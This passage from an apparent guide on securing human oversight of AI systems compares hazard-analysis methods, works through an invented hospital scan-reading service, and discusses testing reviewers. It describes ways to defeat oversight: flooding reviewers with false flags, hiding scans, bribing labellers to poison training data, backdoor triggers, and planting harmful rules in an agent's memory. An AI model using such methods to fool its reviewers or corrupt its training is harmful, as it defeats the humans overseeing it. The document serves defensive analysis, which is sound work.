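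Harrington also extended France's work from operators to managers and organisations. An attacker who can't deceive the security analyst might persuade a manager to mute a troublesome alarm or move staff to another team. The intruder would then get through even though the analyst acted correctly with the information and time available. To find this attack, the hazard analysis team has to ask the same three questions about the manager.

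The analysis can become very large. Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten used France's questions to study why lorry drivers ignored diversions at a busy Dutch port (*Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, 2021). They identified 92 unsafe control actions and more than 400 scenarios, then reduced these to 29 proposed measures. They drew on port documents and interviews with two members of the port's management, and had not yet interviewed drivers.

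Phillips and colleagues also found that an answer to any one of France's questions tends to answer the others. They tried a different set of prompts, based on what drivers wanted to achieve and what the surroundings allowed them to do. One new idea was that a driver might go to a closed terminal just to see whether it was closed. A reviewer might likewise approve an action to find out what it does. With either set of questions, the team may still miss some reasons, and people who do the job may well know them.

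### Human reliability analysis under attack

STPA doesn't estimate how often a person will make a mistake. Human reliability analysis does, and nuclear engineers have used it for decades. The inputs are a list of tasks, a basic error rate for each kind of task and a description of the working conditions. The analyst adjusts each rate for the conditions and combines the results into a probability of failure:

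error probability = basic error rate × time factor × stress factor × training factor × any other factors

SPAR-H, a method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts with a 1% error rate for diagnosing a problem. Barely adequate time multiplies this rate by 10, and high stress doubles it, so someone working under both would be wrong 20% of the time. Poor training would raise the rate further. These values are for nuclear plant operators and may not suit people who review AI outputs, but the method works the same way for both.

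Leveson objects in the STPA Handbook that human error probabilities require errors to follow a statistical pattern, which human errors do not. This seems overstated for ordinary work, because reviewers who do the same task many times often have a fairly stable error rate, which a manager can use to plan staffing. The objection is much stronger when somebody is trying to cause the error.

An attacker can choose which kind of request to send. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests because one kind, which makes up a tenth of them, always fools the reviewer. The 10% average is correct, but an attacker who discovers that kind of request and uses it will succeed every time.

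An attacker can also change the conditions the operator works under. In the SPAR-H example, an attacker who rushed and stressed the operator would raise the error rate from 1% to 20%, so an estimate based on a normal day would be 20 times too low. SPAR-H multiplies the error rate by 50 when instruments are missing or misleading, which would raise the basic rate to 50%. But when Mirsky and colleagues erased cancers from CT scans, radiologists judged 94% of those patients to be healthy. A factor meant for badly designed instruments may be too low for a carefully falsified display.

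The most serious problem concerns adding a second reviewer. The chance that two reviewers both miss something is:

chance that both miss = chance that A misses × chance that B misses when A has missed

Harrington points out that a calculation that treats two events as independent will be wrong if they have a common cause. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of problems. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of problems. But if one false display causes all their errors, the second misses every problem the first misses, so both miss 0.1 × 1 = 10% and the second reviewer adds nothing.

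Human reliability analysts know that two reviewers' errors may not be independent, and they can adjust for this. If reviewers A and B each usually miss 10% of cases, then at the level SPAR-H calls high dependence, B's chance of missing a case that A missed is halfway between 10% and certainty, or 55%. Both reviewers would therefore miss 5.5% of cases. The analyst chooses the level by considering factors such as whether the same people do both tasks and how close together in time they do them. Two reviewers in different countries might therefore seem independent even though an attacker has altered the file they both see.

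The chance that both reviewers are wrong is capped at 10% only while each reviewer's error rate stays at 10%. If a false display misled each of them 94% of the time, both would be wrong in at least 88% of cases, regardless of how their errors overlapped. A second reviewer therefore needs independent evidence and should judge it before learning what the first one decided. Otherwise, each reviewer may also take less care, expecting the other to catch mistakes.

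Human reliability analysis is still useful if defenders treat its result as an estimate of ordinary error. They can also use it to find weak points by working out which condition would raise the error rate most and whether an attacker could change that condition. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) found one study on autonomous ships that combined STPA with a human reliability method. A team could similarly use STPA to find the scenarios and human reliability analysis to estimate how common the accidental ones are.

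### People as participants in a protocol

A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages, such as those a bank and a phone send each other to confirm a payment. Analysts traditionally model only the computers and assume that people follow the instructions. Carl Ellison's *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007) argues for including people as participants in what it calls a "ceremony". The messages in a ceremony include what a screen displays and what one person tells another, so an analyst can ask how an attacker might forge or change them. Ellison points out that some secure protocols depend on ceremonies that nobody can make secure.

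The analyst specifies the messages, what each participant knows, the rules participants follow and what the attacker can do. They also state a property that must always hold, such as "the agent runs only actions that the user has approved". Software then searches for a sequence of events that breaks the property. It produces either a proof that the property holds under the stated assumptions or an example of a successful attack.

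The result depends heavily on the rules given to the person. In *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (2016), Basin, Radomirović and Schmid replaced the perfect user with several kinds of fallible user and found that login methods differed in which human errors they could withstand. Similarly, the proof by Kodathala and colleagues fails if users rely on the agent's explanation. A failed proof of this kind is useful because it identifies exactly which behaviour security depends on.

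This method is good at finding messages that an attacker can forge and actions that can change after approval. It represents tiredness poorly, because the modelled person usually follows the same rules on the first request and the five-hundredth. It can also miss bribery completely. If a user is paid to approve a harmful payment, the system has still run only what the user approved, so the property holds.

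### Which method finds what

The table compares how much each method helps an analyst think of particular attacks. The entries are judgements, and an experienced analyst could find any of these attacks with any method.

| Attack | STRIDE model of oversight | STPA with France's questions | Human reliability analysis | Protocol analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding a reviewer | Weak: the class covers computers | Strong: workload and time pressure | Partial: estimates the effect of workload | Weak |
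| Exploiting over-reliance | Weak | Strong: beliefs and how they form | Partial: a lower rate of checking | Partial: if the modelled person skips a check |
| Falsifying a display | Partial: tampering, but no worked example | Strong: misleading feedback | Partial: a factor for misleading instruments | Strong: forged messages |
| Bribing or threatening a reviewer | Strong: named directly | Partial: conflicting goals | Weak | Weak |
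| Stealing a reviewer's login | Strong: spoofing | Partial: a command from somebody else | Weak | Strong |
| Leaking reviewers' identities | Partial: confidentiality | Weak | Weak | Partial: if the analyst requires secrecy |

STPA with France's questions is the best starting point for most organisations, because it links each attack to a harmful decision and covers the three kinds of attack that depend most on a person's attention and beliefs. STRIDE is a good second step because it covers stolen logins, bribery and leaks, which STPA is less helpful for. Protocol analysis takes specialist skill and is probably worthwhile only for an approval step that protects something valuable. Human reliability analysis can help a manager decide how many reviewers to employ, but it shouldn't be the basis for a claim that an attack is unlikely.

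There is little evidence that any of these methods finds everything. In the STPA Handbook, Leveson reports that STPA found all the scenarios that older methods such as fault trees found and many more, in less time and for less money. In some comparisons, the analysts didn't know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found its cause. This is a good kind of test, but Leveson helped create STPA. The older methods in these comparisons also deal mainly with failures and deviations from normal operation, so finding more software faults than a fault tree doesn't show that STPA would find a bribed moderator.

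Comparisons with security methods are fewer, and their results are more mixed. Yu and colleagues cite a study of vehicle software updates in which STPA-Sec identified more hazards than CHASSIS, a method that combines safety and security analysis. But CHASSIS was better suited to following information through its life cycle. A count of hazards also doesn't show how many hazards a method missed or how many of those it found were important.

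Researchers have started to apply STPA to AI, but few have looked at attacks on people. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried it on three AI systems, including one that warns clinicians about sepsis in premature babies. They concluded that the main steps work for AI but need some adaptation, partly because developers may not know everything a model can do. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to study how people might lose control of AI systems, but excluded malicious people from their analysis. They know of no hazard analysis method that is guaranteed to find every hazard.

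Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers on STPA and machine learning. Only five dealt with security, and only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation. Most of these analyses would therefore have missed an attack on labellers, who work before the system goes into use. Qi and colleagues propose adding control loops for data preparation and training, which would include labellers in the control diagram.

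None of these studies measured how many known attacks on overseers a method would have found. A fair test would give separate teams a description of a system as it was before an attack, such as Uber's login process in 2022, and have each team analyze it with a different method without knowing about the attack. The researchers could then record which teams predicted the attack and how many false leads each produced. Until someone runs such a test, a completed analysis is weak evidence that no attacks exist beyond those the team considered.

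## A worked hazard analysis of AI-assisted scan reading

The hospital service in this example, its staff, its rules and the attacks on it are invented. The figures for how often AI scan-reading software errs and how long radiologists take to read scans come from published studies.

### The invented service

The service reads emergency head CT scans for a group of hospitals, day and night. AI software checks each scan for bleeding, flags suspicious ones as "probable" or "possible" bleeds, and moves them to the top of the reading list. One radiologist at a time reads every scan, flagged or not, and confirms or overrides the AI. A coordinator handles the alarms that come with each flag. Contractors label past scans, which the group uses to retrain the AI.

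The invented service receives five scans an hour, or about 120 a day. Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, studied 844 emergency head scans from three months at a Danish hospital, or about nine a day, so the invented service covers about 13 hospitals of that size. In the Danish study, 7.5% of scans showed a bleed. At that rate, the invented service would scan about nine patients with a bleed each day.

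*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 73 studies in which software caught 92% of bleeds and correctly cleared 94% of scans without one. The invented AI performs equally well, but real products vary. The table applies three published error rates to 1,000 of the service's scans.

| Source of the error rates | Correct flags | False flags | Missed bleeds | Average wait for an unflagged scan |
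|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis of 73 studies (used here) | 69 | 56 | 6 | 57 minutes |
| Antulov and colleagues | 65 | 241 | 10 | 71 minutes |
| *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* | 70 | 35 | 5 | 56 minutes |

The waits come from a queue model by Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*. In its simplest version, one radiologist reads flagged scans before all others and breaks off from an unflagged scan when a flag arrives. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite reading times of about eight and a half minutes for a normal scan and 13 to 14 minutes for one with a bleed, so ten minutes is a reasonable average. The radiologist then spends 83% of the time reading, including 10% on flagged scans:

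average wait for an unflagged scan = 10 ÷ [(1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.83)] − 10 ≈ 57 minutes

Without the AI, scans would wait 50 minutes on average. With it, flagged scans wait about one minute, or nine if the radiologist finishes the current scan first. The AI adds no reading capacity, so flagged patients wait less only because everyone else waits longer. A patient whose bleed the AI misses waits seven minutes longer than they would without it.

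These waits are realistic. Fifty minutes of waiting and ten of reading add up to an hour. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Damar, Yaman and Gokdemir, 2026) reports an average of 71 minutes from scan to signed report at a Turkish hospital.

### Losses and hazards

The group wants to prevent avoidable deaths and injuries and the exposure of private records. Its analysis team names four hazards.

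| Hazard | What the patient could lose |
|---|---|
| A patient with a brain bleed has no correct report two hours after the scan | Life or brain function |
| A patient without a bleed has a report of one | Health, through needless surgery or through missing a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke |
| A patient with another urgent condition has no report after two hours | Life or health |
| Someone without permission can read patients' scans | Privacy |

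The two-hour limit is an invented target, and the service can't reliably meet it. In the queue model, about one scan in seven would take longer than that even without AI or an attacker, so the team has already found a staffing problem.

The hazard to patients with other urgent conditions can arise even when everything works as designed. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, found that AI triage software can substantially delay the diagnosis of urgent conditions it isn't designed to detect. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which covers another use of STPA in medical imaging, explains that the method is used to find unsafe interactions between components that each work correctly.

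### The control structure

The team lists what each person can do, what information they receive, and which of their beliefs could be false.

| Person | Control actions | Feedback | Beliefs that could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Opens a scan, reports a bleed or no bleed, orders a repeat scan | Reading list, AI flag, image, calls from wards | "The AI would have flagged a bleed." "Every unread scan is on my list." |
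| Coordinator | Calls the radiologist, mutes a type of flag, calls in a second radiologist | Alarms, length of the queue, calls from wards | "These flags are a software fault." "A muted flag can wait." |
| Labeller | Marks a past scan as showing a bleed or not, outlines the bleed | Written guide, score for agreement with other labellers | "Somebody checks my labels." |
| AI manager | Releases a retrained AI, sets how suspicious a scan must be before the AI flags it | Test results, complaints from staff | "The labels are sound." |

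The AI is officially an adviser, but it also determines which scan the radiologist sees next. Rismani and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their sepsis warning system, which acted as a controller if the hospital required physicians to follow it. They advise analysts to let a component's role change with how people use it.

The table also shows that labellers never learn what happened to the patient, so they can't discover their own mistakes. Rismani and colleagues found similar gaps between the teams that create data and the teams that build models with it.

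### Unsafe control actions

Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, writes an unsafe control action as a sentence that names who acts, the type of error, the action, the circumstances and the resulting hazard. An example for this service is "The radiologist does not issue a report when a scan shows a bleed, so a patient with a bleed goes undiagnosed." The table shortens these sentences to fit.

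| Type | Radiologist | Coordinator | Labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Issues no report on a scan that shows a bleed | Doesn't call the radiologist about an urgent unread scan | Skips difficult scans, so the AI never learns from them |
| Wrongly given | Reports no bleed when there is one, or a bleed when there is none | Mutes flags that include real bleeds | Marks a bleed as a harmless calcium deposit |
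| Mistimed | Reports a bleed after treatment could have helped | Calls in a second radiologist when scans are already overdue | Labels a scan before the follow-up scan that settles the diagnosis |
| Wrong duration | Stops searching the scan after finding one problem | Leaves a mute on after the false flags have stopped | Keeps using an old rule after the guide has changed |

The duration type suits continuous commands such as braking better than single decisions such as issuing a report. It is still useful here because searching a scan, muting a flag and following a guide all last for some time.

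### Four loss scenarios

#### A radiologist relies on a missing flag

An insider changes the AI's settings so that it catches 80% of bleeds instead of 92%. In every 1,000 scans, it now misses 15 bleeds instead of 6. The radiologist still reads every scan, but has learned to read unflagged ones quickly because more than 99% of them have been clear. The newly missed bleeds are probably small, like most of those the software missed in Denmark, and the radiologist reports some of them as clear.

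Radiologists don't always fail in this way. Khoruzhaya and colleagues compared AI results with radiologists' reports on 3,409 scans from 67 medical organisations in Moscow. The AI missed 45 bleeds, and the radiologists, who could see its results, reported all 45. The radiologists missed 12 others, all of which the AI had found. This is encouraging, but nobody had tampered with the AI. The experts who decided the correct answers could also see both sets of results, which may have made them less likely to notice a bleed that the AI and the radiologists had both missed.

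The hospital can detect an increase in the AI's misses by counting the ones its radiologists catch. Over-reliance on the AI removes that warning, because a bleed that the radiologist also misses isn't counted. The team therefore needs a check that doesn't depend on the radiologist on duty.

Experts in Moscow reviewed 80 random scans a month for each AI product. In the invented service, 80 unflagged scans would contain on average about 0.5 missed bleeds before the insider's change and 1.3 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Running 200 stored scans with known bleeds through the AI every night would be a better way to detect the change. The AI should miss the same 16 or so each time before the change and about 40 after it. This test works only if the insider cannot edit the stored scans or the results.

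#### A coordinator mutes too many flags

An attacker causes the AI to raise more false flags, perhaps by degrading the images that reach it. Damar and colleagues traced 5 of 17 false alarms to image artefacts. Flags rise from 15 to 37 a day, and about four in five are false. The coordinator assumes the software is faulty and mutes "possible" flags. In this service, muting a flag also returns the scan to its ordinary place in the list. The mute stays on after the attack ends, so a patient with a small bleed waits an hour or more instead of a minute.

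Staff would have little reason to suspect an attack, because the Danish error rates would produce 37 flags a day even without one. Antulov and colleagues found that thickened membranes around the brain caused 71 of their 203 false alarms and one kind of calcium deposit caused 58. They tested an older version of the software, and the figures submitted for US clearance of a later version are much better.

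The team decides that a mute may silence the alarm but must never change the reading order. This protects the patient with a small bleed but delays others, because falsely flagged scans also stay at the top. Unflagged scans would wait 71 minutes on average during the attack, so the coordinator also needs the authority to call in a second radiologist early.

#### A scan disappears from the list

An intruder on the hospital network changes a scan's status to "reported". The scan disappears from the radiologist's list, and the coordinator's alarm closes automatically. Ward staff expect a phone call about any bleed, so they may take the silence as good news.

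The AI flagged the bleed correctly and nobody altered the image. A more accurate AI, a signature on the image or better training would not have helped, because the radiologist never had a decision to make.

A program should look for scans that the list shows as reported but for which the archive holds no signed report. This should almost never happen by chance. The program should identify scans from the scanners' own logs, in case the intruder deletes an entry from the list completely. An alarm for every scan that has no report after an hour would work less well, because more than a third of unflagged scans take that long on an ordinary day. The alarm would go off around 40 times a day, and the coordinator would soon want to mute it.

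#### A bribed labeller retrains the AI

A criminal pays a labeller to mark small bleeds as calcium deposits. Calcium deposits cause many false flags, so the hospital has asked the contractors to label more of them correctly. The false labels therefore look like the corrections the hospital wanted.

Suppose the retrained AI, per 1,000 scans, raises 28 false flags instead of 56 but misses 12 bleeds instead of 6. Its overall accuracy rises from 93.9% to 96.0%, so an AI manager who looks only at accuracy, or at complaints about false flags, would release it.

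The team therefore compares the old and new versions on 300 scans that show bleeds and that the contractors have never seen. The old version should miss about 24 and the new one about 48, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The service sees nine bleeds a day, so collecting the scans takes about a month. Neuroradiologists employed by the hospital have to label them, which takes time away from patients.

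The criminal's motive is the least plausible part of this scenario, since few people would profit if strangers' bleeds were missed. An extortionist might, or someone who wanted to discredit the software's maker. But the comparison would also catch honest labelling mistakes that had the same effect, so the hospital could justify it even if it doubted that such a criminal exists.

### Requirements, owners and tests

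Each requirement has one owner, who can change the relevant part of the service and has to answer if the test fails.

| Scenario | Safety requirement | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing flag | A program checks the AI every night on 200 known bleeds, and any change in the AI's settings needs two people | AI manager | Lower the AI's sensitivity on a copy of the system and confirm that the next check reports it |
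| Muted flags | A mute ends with the shift and never changes the reading order | Coordinators' manager | Replay a day with 37 flags and confirm that a muted real bleed still goes to the top |
| Vanished scan | The coordinator gets an alarm within five minutes if a scan marked "reported" has no signed report | Head of imaging IT | Change the status of a dummy scan and time the alarm |
| False labels | The hospital releases no AI that misses more bleeds than the current version, overall or among small bleeds | Clinical lead for AI | Plant false labels in a copy of the training data, retrain, and confirm that the comparison blocks the release |

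The nightly check protects the AI's performance but doesn't measure whether radiologists trust the AI too much. To measure that, the head of radiology would need to mix unflagged scans with known small bleeds into practice lists and count how many the radiologists find. The release rule is also strict enough to reject some harmless new versions by chance, so the clinical lead should be able to order a second comparison on fresh scans.

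### Starting from ATLAS instead

The team now sets its findings aside and works through MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. MITRE tags each entry with the kinds of system it applies to, and software that classifies scans counts as "Predictive AI". An analyst who filtered on that tag to shorten the catalogue would have to add back phishing and the use of stolen accounts, because MITRE tags both only as "Enterprise", its label for ordinary computer systems.

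| Problem in the scan-reading service | Found with STPA | Found with ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor's labels are false | Yes | Yes, under *Data* |
| False flags take up the coordinator's time | Yes | Yes, under *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* |
| A mute stays on after the false flags stop | Yes | No |
| The radiologist trusts a missing flag | Yes | No |
| Somebody marks an unread scan as reported | Yes | No |
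| Patients with other urgent conditions wait behind false flags | Yes | No |
| Visible errors make staff distrust correct flags | No | In part, under *Erode AI Model Integrity* |
| Somebody alters a scan so that the AI misreads it | No | Yes, under *Evade AI Model* |
| A hidden trigger makes the AI miss chosen bleeds | No | Yes, under *Insert Backdoor Trigger* |
| The AI arrives from its supplier already tampered with | No | Yes, under *Model* |
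| A flood of requests stops the AI | No | Yes, under *Denial of AI Service* |
| Somebody extracts patient data or a copy of the AI by querying it | No | Yes, under *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* |
| Somebody signs reports with a radiologist's stolen login | No | Yes, under *Valid Accounts* |

The team would have protected the AI fairly well using only ATLAS, but it would not have changed the mute or the reading list. If it had used only STPA, it would have missed several well-known ways to corrupt the AI.

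### What the STPA pass missed

Most of these gaps come from the team's choice to list unsafe actions only for the radiologist, the coordinator and the labeller. The team could have treated the AI as a controller too, with "does not flag a scan that shows a bleed" as an unsafe action. An altered scan, a hidden trigger, a tampered model and an outage would all be possible causes of that action. But using STPA won't reveal that a hidden trigger is possible, so someone on the team has to know that already or look it up in a catalogue such as ATLAS.

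The team should have noticed that its analysis was incomplete, because none of the 12 unsafe actions in its table could lead to the privacy hazard, the exposure of a patient's scans. When no unsafe action leads to a hazard, the team has probably left out a controller, in this case the AI manager who decides who may query the AI.

The team also considered that radiologists might trust the AI too much, but not that they might trust it too little, which an attacker could cause by adding false flags. According to *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, around 40% to 50% of flags are false when hospitals use such software on all emergency patients. The hospital could ask a second radiologist to check flagged scans that the first one reports as clear. That would add about seven readings a day, or a little over an hour of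 work.

An outage should rank near the top of the list because staff may not notice it. The service gets 15 flags a day, so about 15% of three-hour periods would pass without one even if the AI were working. In the Danish study, the software sent back marked images only when it suspected a bleed, and the researchers counted every other scan as clear. A hospital that followed the same rule couldn't tell a clear scan from one the AI had never checked. The AI should send a "checked" message for every scan, and the coordinator should get an alarm if one is missing. While the AI is down, patients with bleeds would wait about 50 minutes instead of one.

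The team can also use the hazards to rank the ATLAS entries. Stealing a copy of the AI does not by itself delay any patient, but MITRE notes that attackers can use an offline copy to check that an attack works, and the victim is unlikely to notice this testing. So the theft matters more if the hospital has no defence against altered scans. A stolen login is more urgent, because its holder could sign a false report immediately.

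### Limits of an invented example

The hospital and its weaknesses are invented, and a real service may not have a mute that changes the reading order. The same author wrote both lists and knew what each would contain, so the number of problems in each can't show which method is better.

Real teams also miss many risks. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two groups of five staff who analysed the same London blood-thinning clinic on the same day, each with a different method. One group found 61 risks and the other 72, and fewer than half of each group's risks matched the other's. The researchers estimated from the overlap that there might be 190 in total. Neither method was STPA. The sessions lasted only two and six hours, so a longer analysis might have found more.

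Both groups in that study largely missed problems in communication with family doctors, which earlier investigations had identified as a key risk. Their diagram covered only the steps that the clinic controlled. The invented analysis has a similar gap, because it stops when the radiologist signs the report. It doesn't cover an attacker who telephones the ward with a false result, or one who threatens to reveal a radiologist's past mistakes. The threat is left out partly because the team didn't include reputation in its list of losses, whereas Rismani and colleagues included the physician's reputation in theirs.

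Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and then compare their lists. For a service like this one, the analysts should include a night coordinator and a labeller, both of whom may know of shortcuts that no diagram shows.

A hospital should also compare the result with its own incident records. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, did this after two hospital teams had analysed how staff gave two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents on record, seven involved missed doses, which neither team had listed as a possible failure.

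## Testing whether human review holds under attack

A hazard analysis can identify a decision that depends on one radiologist, but measuring how often the radiologist gets it wrong requires a test. Security teams already test software controls. For example, they send known malicious files to a malware filter and record how many it catches, how many harmless files it blocks, and how long it takes. They can test an overseer the same way, by measuring the share of harmful items the overseer stops, the share of harmless items wrongly rejected, and the time per decision.

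A test of human review has to count both missed attacks and wrongly rejected legitimate items, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every attack. It also has to record the conditions, since a catch rate measured on a quiet morning is a poor guide to how reviewers perform at the end of a night shift during a flood of alarms.

### Penetration tests that include the human decision

In a penetration test, an organisation pays people to attack its own systems. Testers usually succeed by gaining something they shouldn't have, such as an administrator's account. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, published in July 2026, argues that this standard misses attacks in which nobody breaks into anything. Under its definition, testers also succeed if they find a realistic way to make an AI system defeat its own purpose, though errors that no attacker caused don't count.

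The testers begin with what the human review is meant to ensure, for example that nobody closes a serious security incident without good evidence and an analyst's confirmation. They work out which AI behaviour affects this and how an attacker could influence it, and they decide in advance what will count as a failure. In the paper's example, an AI assistant summarises alerts for security analysts, and the attacker can only plant text in material the assistant reads. The testers first confirm that the assistant escalates a known serious alert. They then repeat the run many times with the planted text and record how often the assistant plays the incident down.

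The failure criteria in this example cover only what the assistant writes or does, so a recommendation to close a serious incident counts as a failure even if every analyst would reject it. To test the analyst's decision, testers would need to add a criterion such as "the analyst closes the incident" and have real analysts work through a normal queue. The paper, which is conceptual and reports no experiments, calls for tests of people and AI deciding together under attack, but it lists this as an open research problem and offers no method.

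It also recommends repeating tests when the model, its instructions or its permissions change. The same should apply when an organisation changes its staffing or screens, since either could affect how well people review.

### Planted cases in live work

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with software called threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to stop the bag, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records the result. This measures how well screeners detect threats at their usual pace, with the usual noise and boredom.

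The planted images probably also make screeners pay more attention. Real bombs are extremely rare, which makes them easier to miss, and the planted images make targets more common and give screeners immediate feedback. The measured catch rate therefore applies only while the programme is running. Screeners may also learn to recognise the stored pictures, which would raise their scores without helping them find a new weapon.

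A hospital could test whether its radiologists rely too much on AI by adding an old scan with a small bleed to the reading list under a dummy patient's name. The AI's result on that scan has to be wrong, because if the AI flags the bleed, the test mostly measures whether the radiologist notices the flag. The hospital should also plant healthy scans with false flags. *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the UK's data regulator, the ICO, suggests a version of this called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation uses deliberately misleading information to check that human reviewers make a real contribution.

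Each planted case needs a safe ending. A surgeon must not be called out for a dummy bleed, and the system must be unable to run a planted command. Planted cases also take time from real ones. In the invented scan-reading service, five planted scans a day would raise the average wait for a report from an hour to about 76 minutes. The hospital should pay for extra reading time rather than plant scans only when the list is short, because then it would learn nothing about busy periods.

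### Exercises and simulations

In an authorised exercise, testers simulate attacks on working staff. They might phone a moderator while posing as a colleague, or send an analyst a burst of harmless alarms just before a shift ends. An exercise can test the whole response, including whether the moderator reports the call and whether a supervisor acts on the report.

Organisations can run only a few such exercises, and the results depend heavily on the testers' approach. In the phishing trial at UC San Diego Health, the wording of the email greatly changed how many staff clicked. A hospital that sent only one message could therefore have concluded that almost none of its staff would fall for phishing or that many would, depending on the wording.

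Bribery is harder to test, because offering staff a fake bribe would tempt people who might never have been offered a real one. Instead, a trusted employee could play the corrupt reviewer. With a manager's permission, the employee makes agreed wrong decisions on dummy cases, and the organisation sees whether its checks catch them. This measures the damage one corrupt reviewer could do, but not how many reviewers would accept a bribe.

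In a simulation, volunteers or off-duty staff judge invented cases while a researcher controls the conditions. The researcher might randomly give half the participants 20 requests an hour and the other half 60. If the second group misses more, the heavier load is the likely cause. Simulations also let researchers try attacks that would endanger patients in a working hospital.

But participants know they are being tested. Some will look harder because they expect a trick, and others will click through because a mistake has no consequences for them. The first effect can be large. In Mirsky and colleagues' experiment, fake cancers added to scans fooled radiologists far less often once they knew about the tampering. A hospital that announced such a test in advance would seriously underestimate its risk.

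| Design | What it measures best | How knowing about the test affects people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | The catch rate in ordinary work | They may be more alert all the time, since any case could be a test | Covers only attacks that fit into a single case |
| Authorised exercise | Whether staff report an attack and recover from it | Little effect at first, but word spreads after the first attempt | Too few attempts for a reliable rate |
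| Simulation | The effect of one change, such as less time | They may expect a trick, or not care about mistakes | A poor guide to the miss rate at work |

An organisation could use simulations to choose between two displays, planted cases to see how well the chosen one works, and occasional exercises to test what happens after someone becomes suspicious.

### What a perfect score proves

Some AI agents keep a memory of notes from earlier tasks to guide later ones. An attacker who gets a harmful rule into those notes could influence the agent long after the original conversation. In *VERIFICAGENT*, Nguyen, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that combines automatic filters with human review. In each of 60 trials, they gave an agent a harmful instruction, such as never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files. The filters stopped 47 of the instructions. The other 13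 reached the agent's provisional memory, and human reviewers removed them all.

This is a good result, but 13 cases are too few to show that reviewers rarely miss anything. If each case is independent, then:

chance of no misses = (1 − true miss rate)^(number of cases)

If the reviewers' true miss rate were 21%, their chance of catching all 13 entries would be 0.79¹³, or about 5%. A perfect score is even less likely at higher miss rates, so the result leaves any true miss rate up to about 21% plausible at 95% confidence. This is a one-sided limit, and the two-sided intervals that many papers report would reach about 25%.

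Zero misses in n trials rules out miss rates above roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence. When the miss rate p is small, the chance of no misses in n trials is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3.

| Harmful cases, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) | Estimate from 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 23.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
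| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A single miss considerably raises the upper limit on a reviewer's estimated miss rate. A reviewer who catches 99 of 100 harmful cases could have a true miss rate of up to about 4.7%.

The number of cases to use when estimating a miss rate depends on who or what is being judged. In the memory study, it is 13 for the reviewers alone, because they saw 13 harmful entries. For the filters and reviewers together, it is 60, which puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 5%. If ten reviewers each catch all ten of their planted cases, the organisation can rule out an average miss rate above about 3%. But any one of those reviewers, judged on ten cases alone, could have a miss rate of up to 26%.

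The calculation also assumes that the test counts every harmful case. Nguyen and colleagues counted an instruction as surviving only if it appeared in memory almost word for word, with at most two edits. A rule with the same effect in different words could have survived without being counted.

In a separate internal test, an AI tool that highlighted suspicious phrases cut review time from about 72 seconds per entry to 8.4. The timings don't show whether reviewers missed more at the faster pace, and a reviewer who reads only the highlighted phrases could miss a harmful rule the tool doesn't highlight. The researchers warn that a working assistant may produce thousands of memory entries a day. At 8.4 seconds each, 3,000 entries would take one person seven hours.

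### Attackers who adapt

Even a large random test can't show how often a determined attacker will succeed, because the attacker can look for the one kind of request that always fools a reviewer. If that kind makes up 0.5% of harmful requests, a random test of 300 harmful requests has a 22% chance of containing none. The reviewer could then get a perfect score, and the organisation would conclude that the miss rate is below 1%.

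Testers looking for such weaknesses also have to adapt. They can study which planted cases came closest to getting through, vary them and try again. If they find a kind of request that gets past reviewers 40% of the time, a real attacker could do at least that well. If they find nothing, how much that shows depends on how hard they tried, so their report should include how many people tried, for how long and what they knew about the reviewers.

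Testing reviewers on random cases puts an upper limit on their average miss rate, and an adaptive search for attacks puts a lower limit on what the best attack can achieve. Both are useful, but even together they don't put an upper limit on the best attack. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* rightly treats testers' failure to get through as evidence only about the scenarios they tried.

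A good test result doesn't justify removing other protections. If a mistaken payment would ruin a company, a limit on payment amounts is still useful even when reviewers have caught every planted request.

### Consent, stress and blame

These tests only work if staff don't know which cases are planted, so they involve some deception. A reasonable compromise is for staff to agree to the programme in advance, knowing that planted cases exist, what kinds to expect and who sees the results, but not when a case will appear. An organisation should not send fake threats to unsuspecting moderators, because the threats would frighten them. It can instead test the reporting channel by having a volunteer file a mock report.

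A testing programme can also lead staff to dismiss a real attack as a test. They need to treat every suspicious case as real until someone tells them it was planted. An exercise also needs a person who can stop it at once if a real emergency begins.

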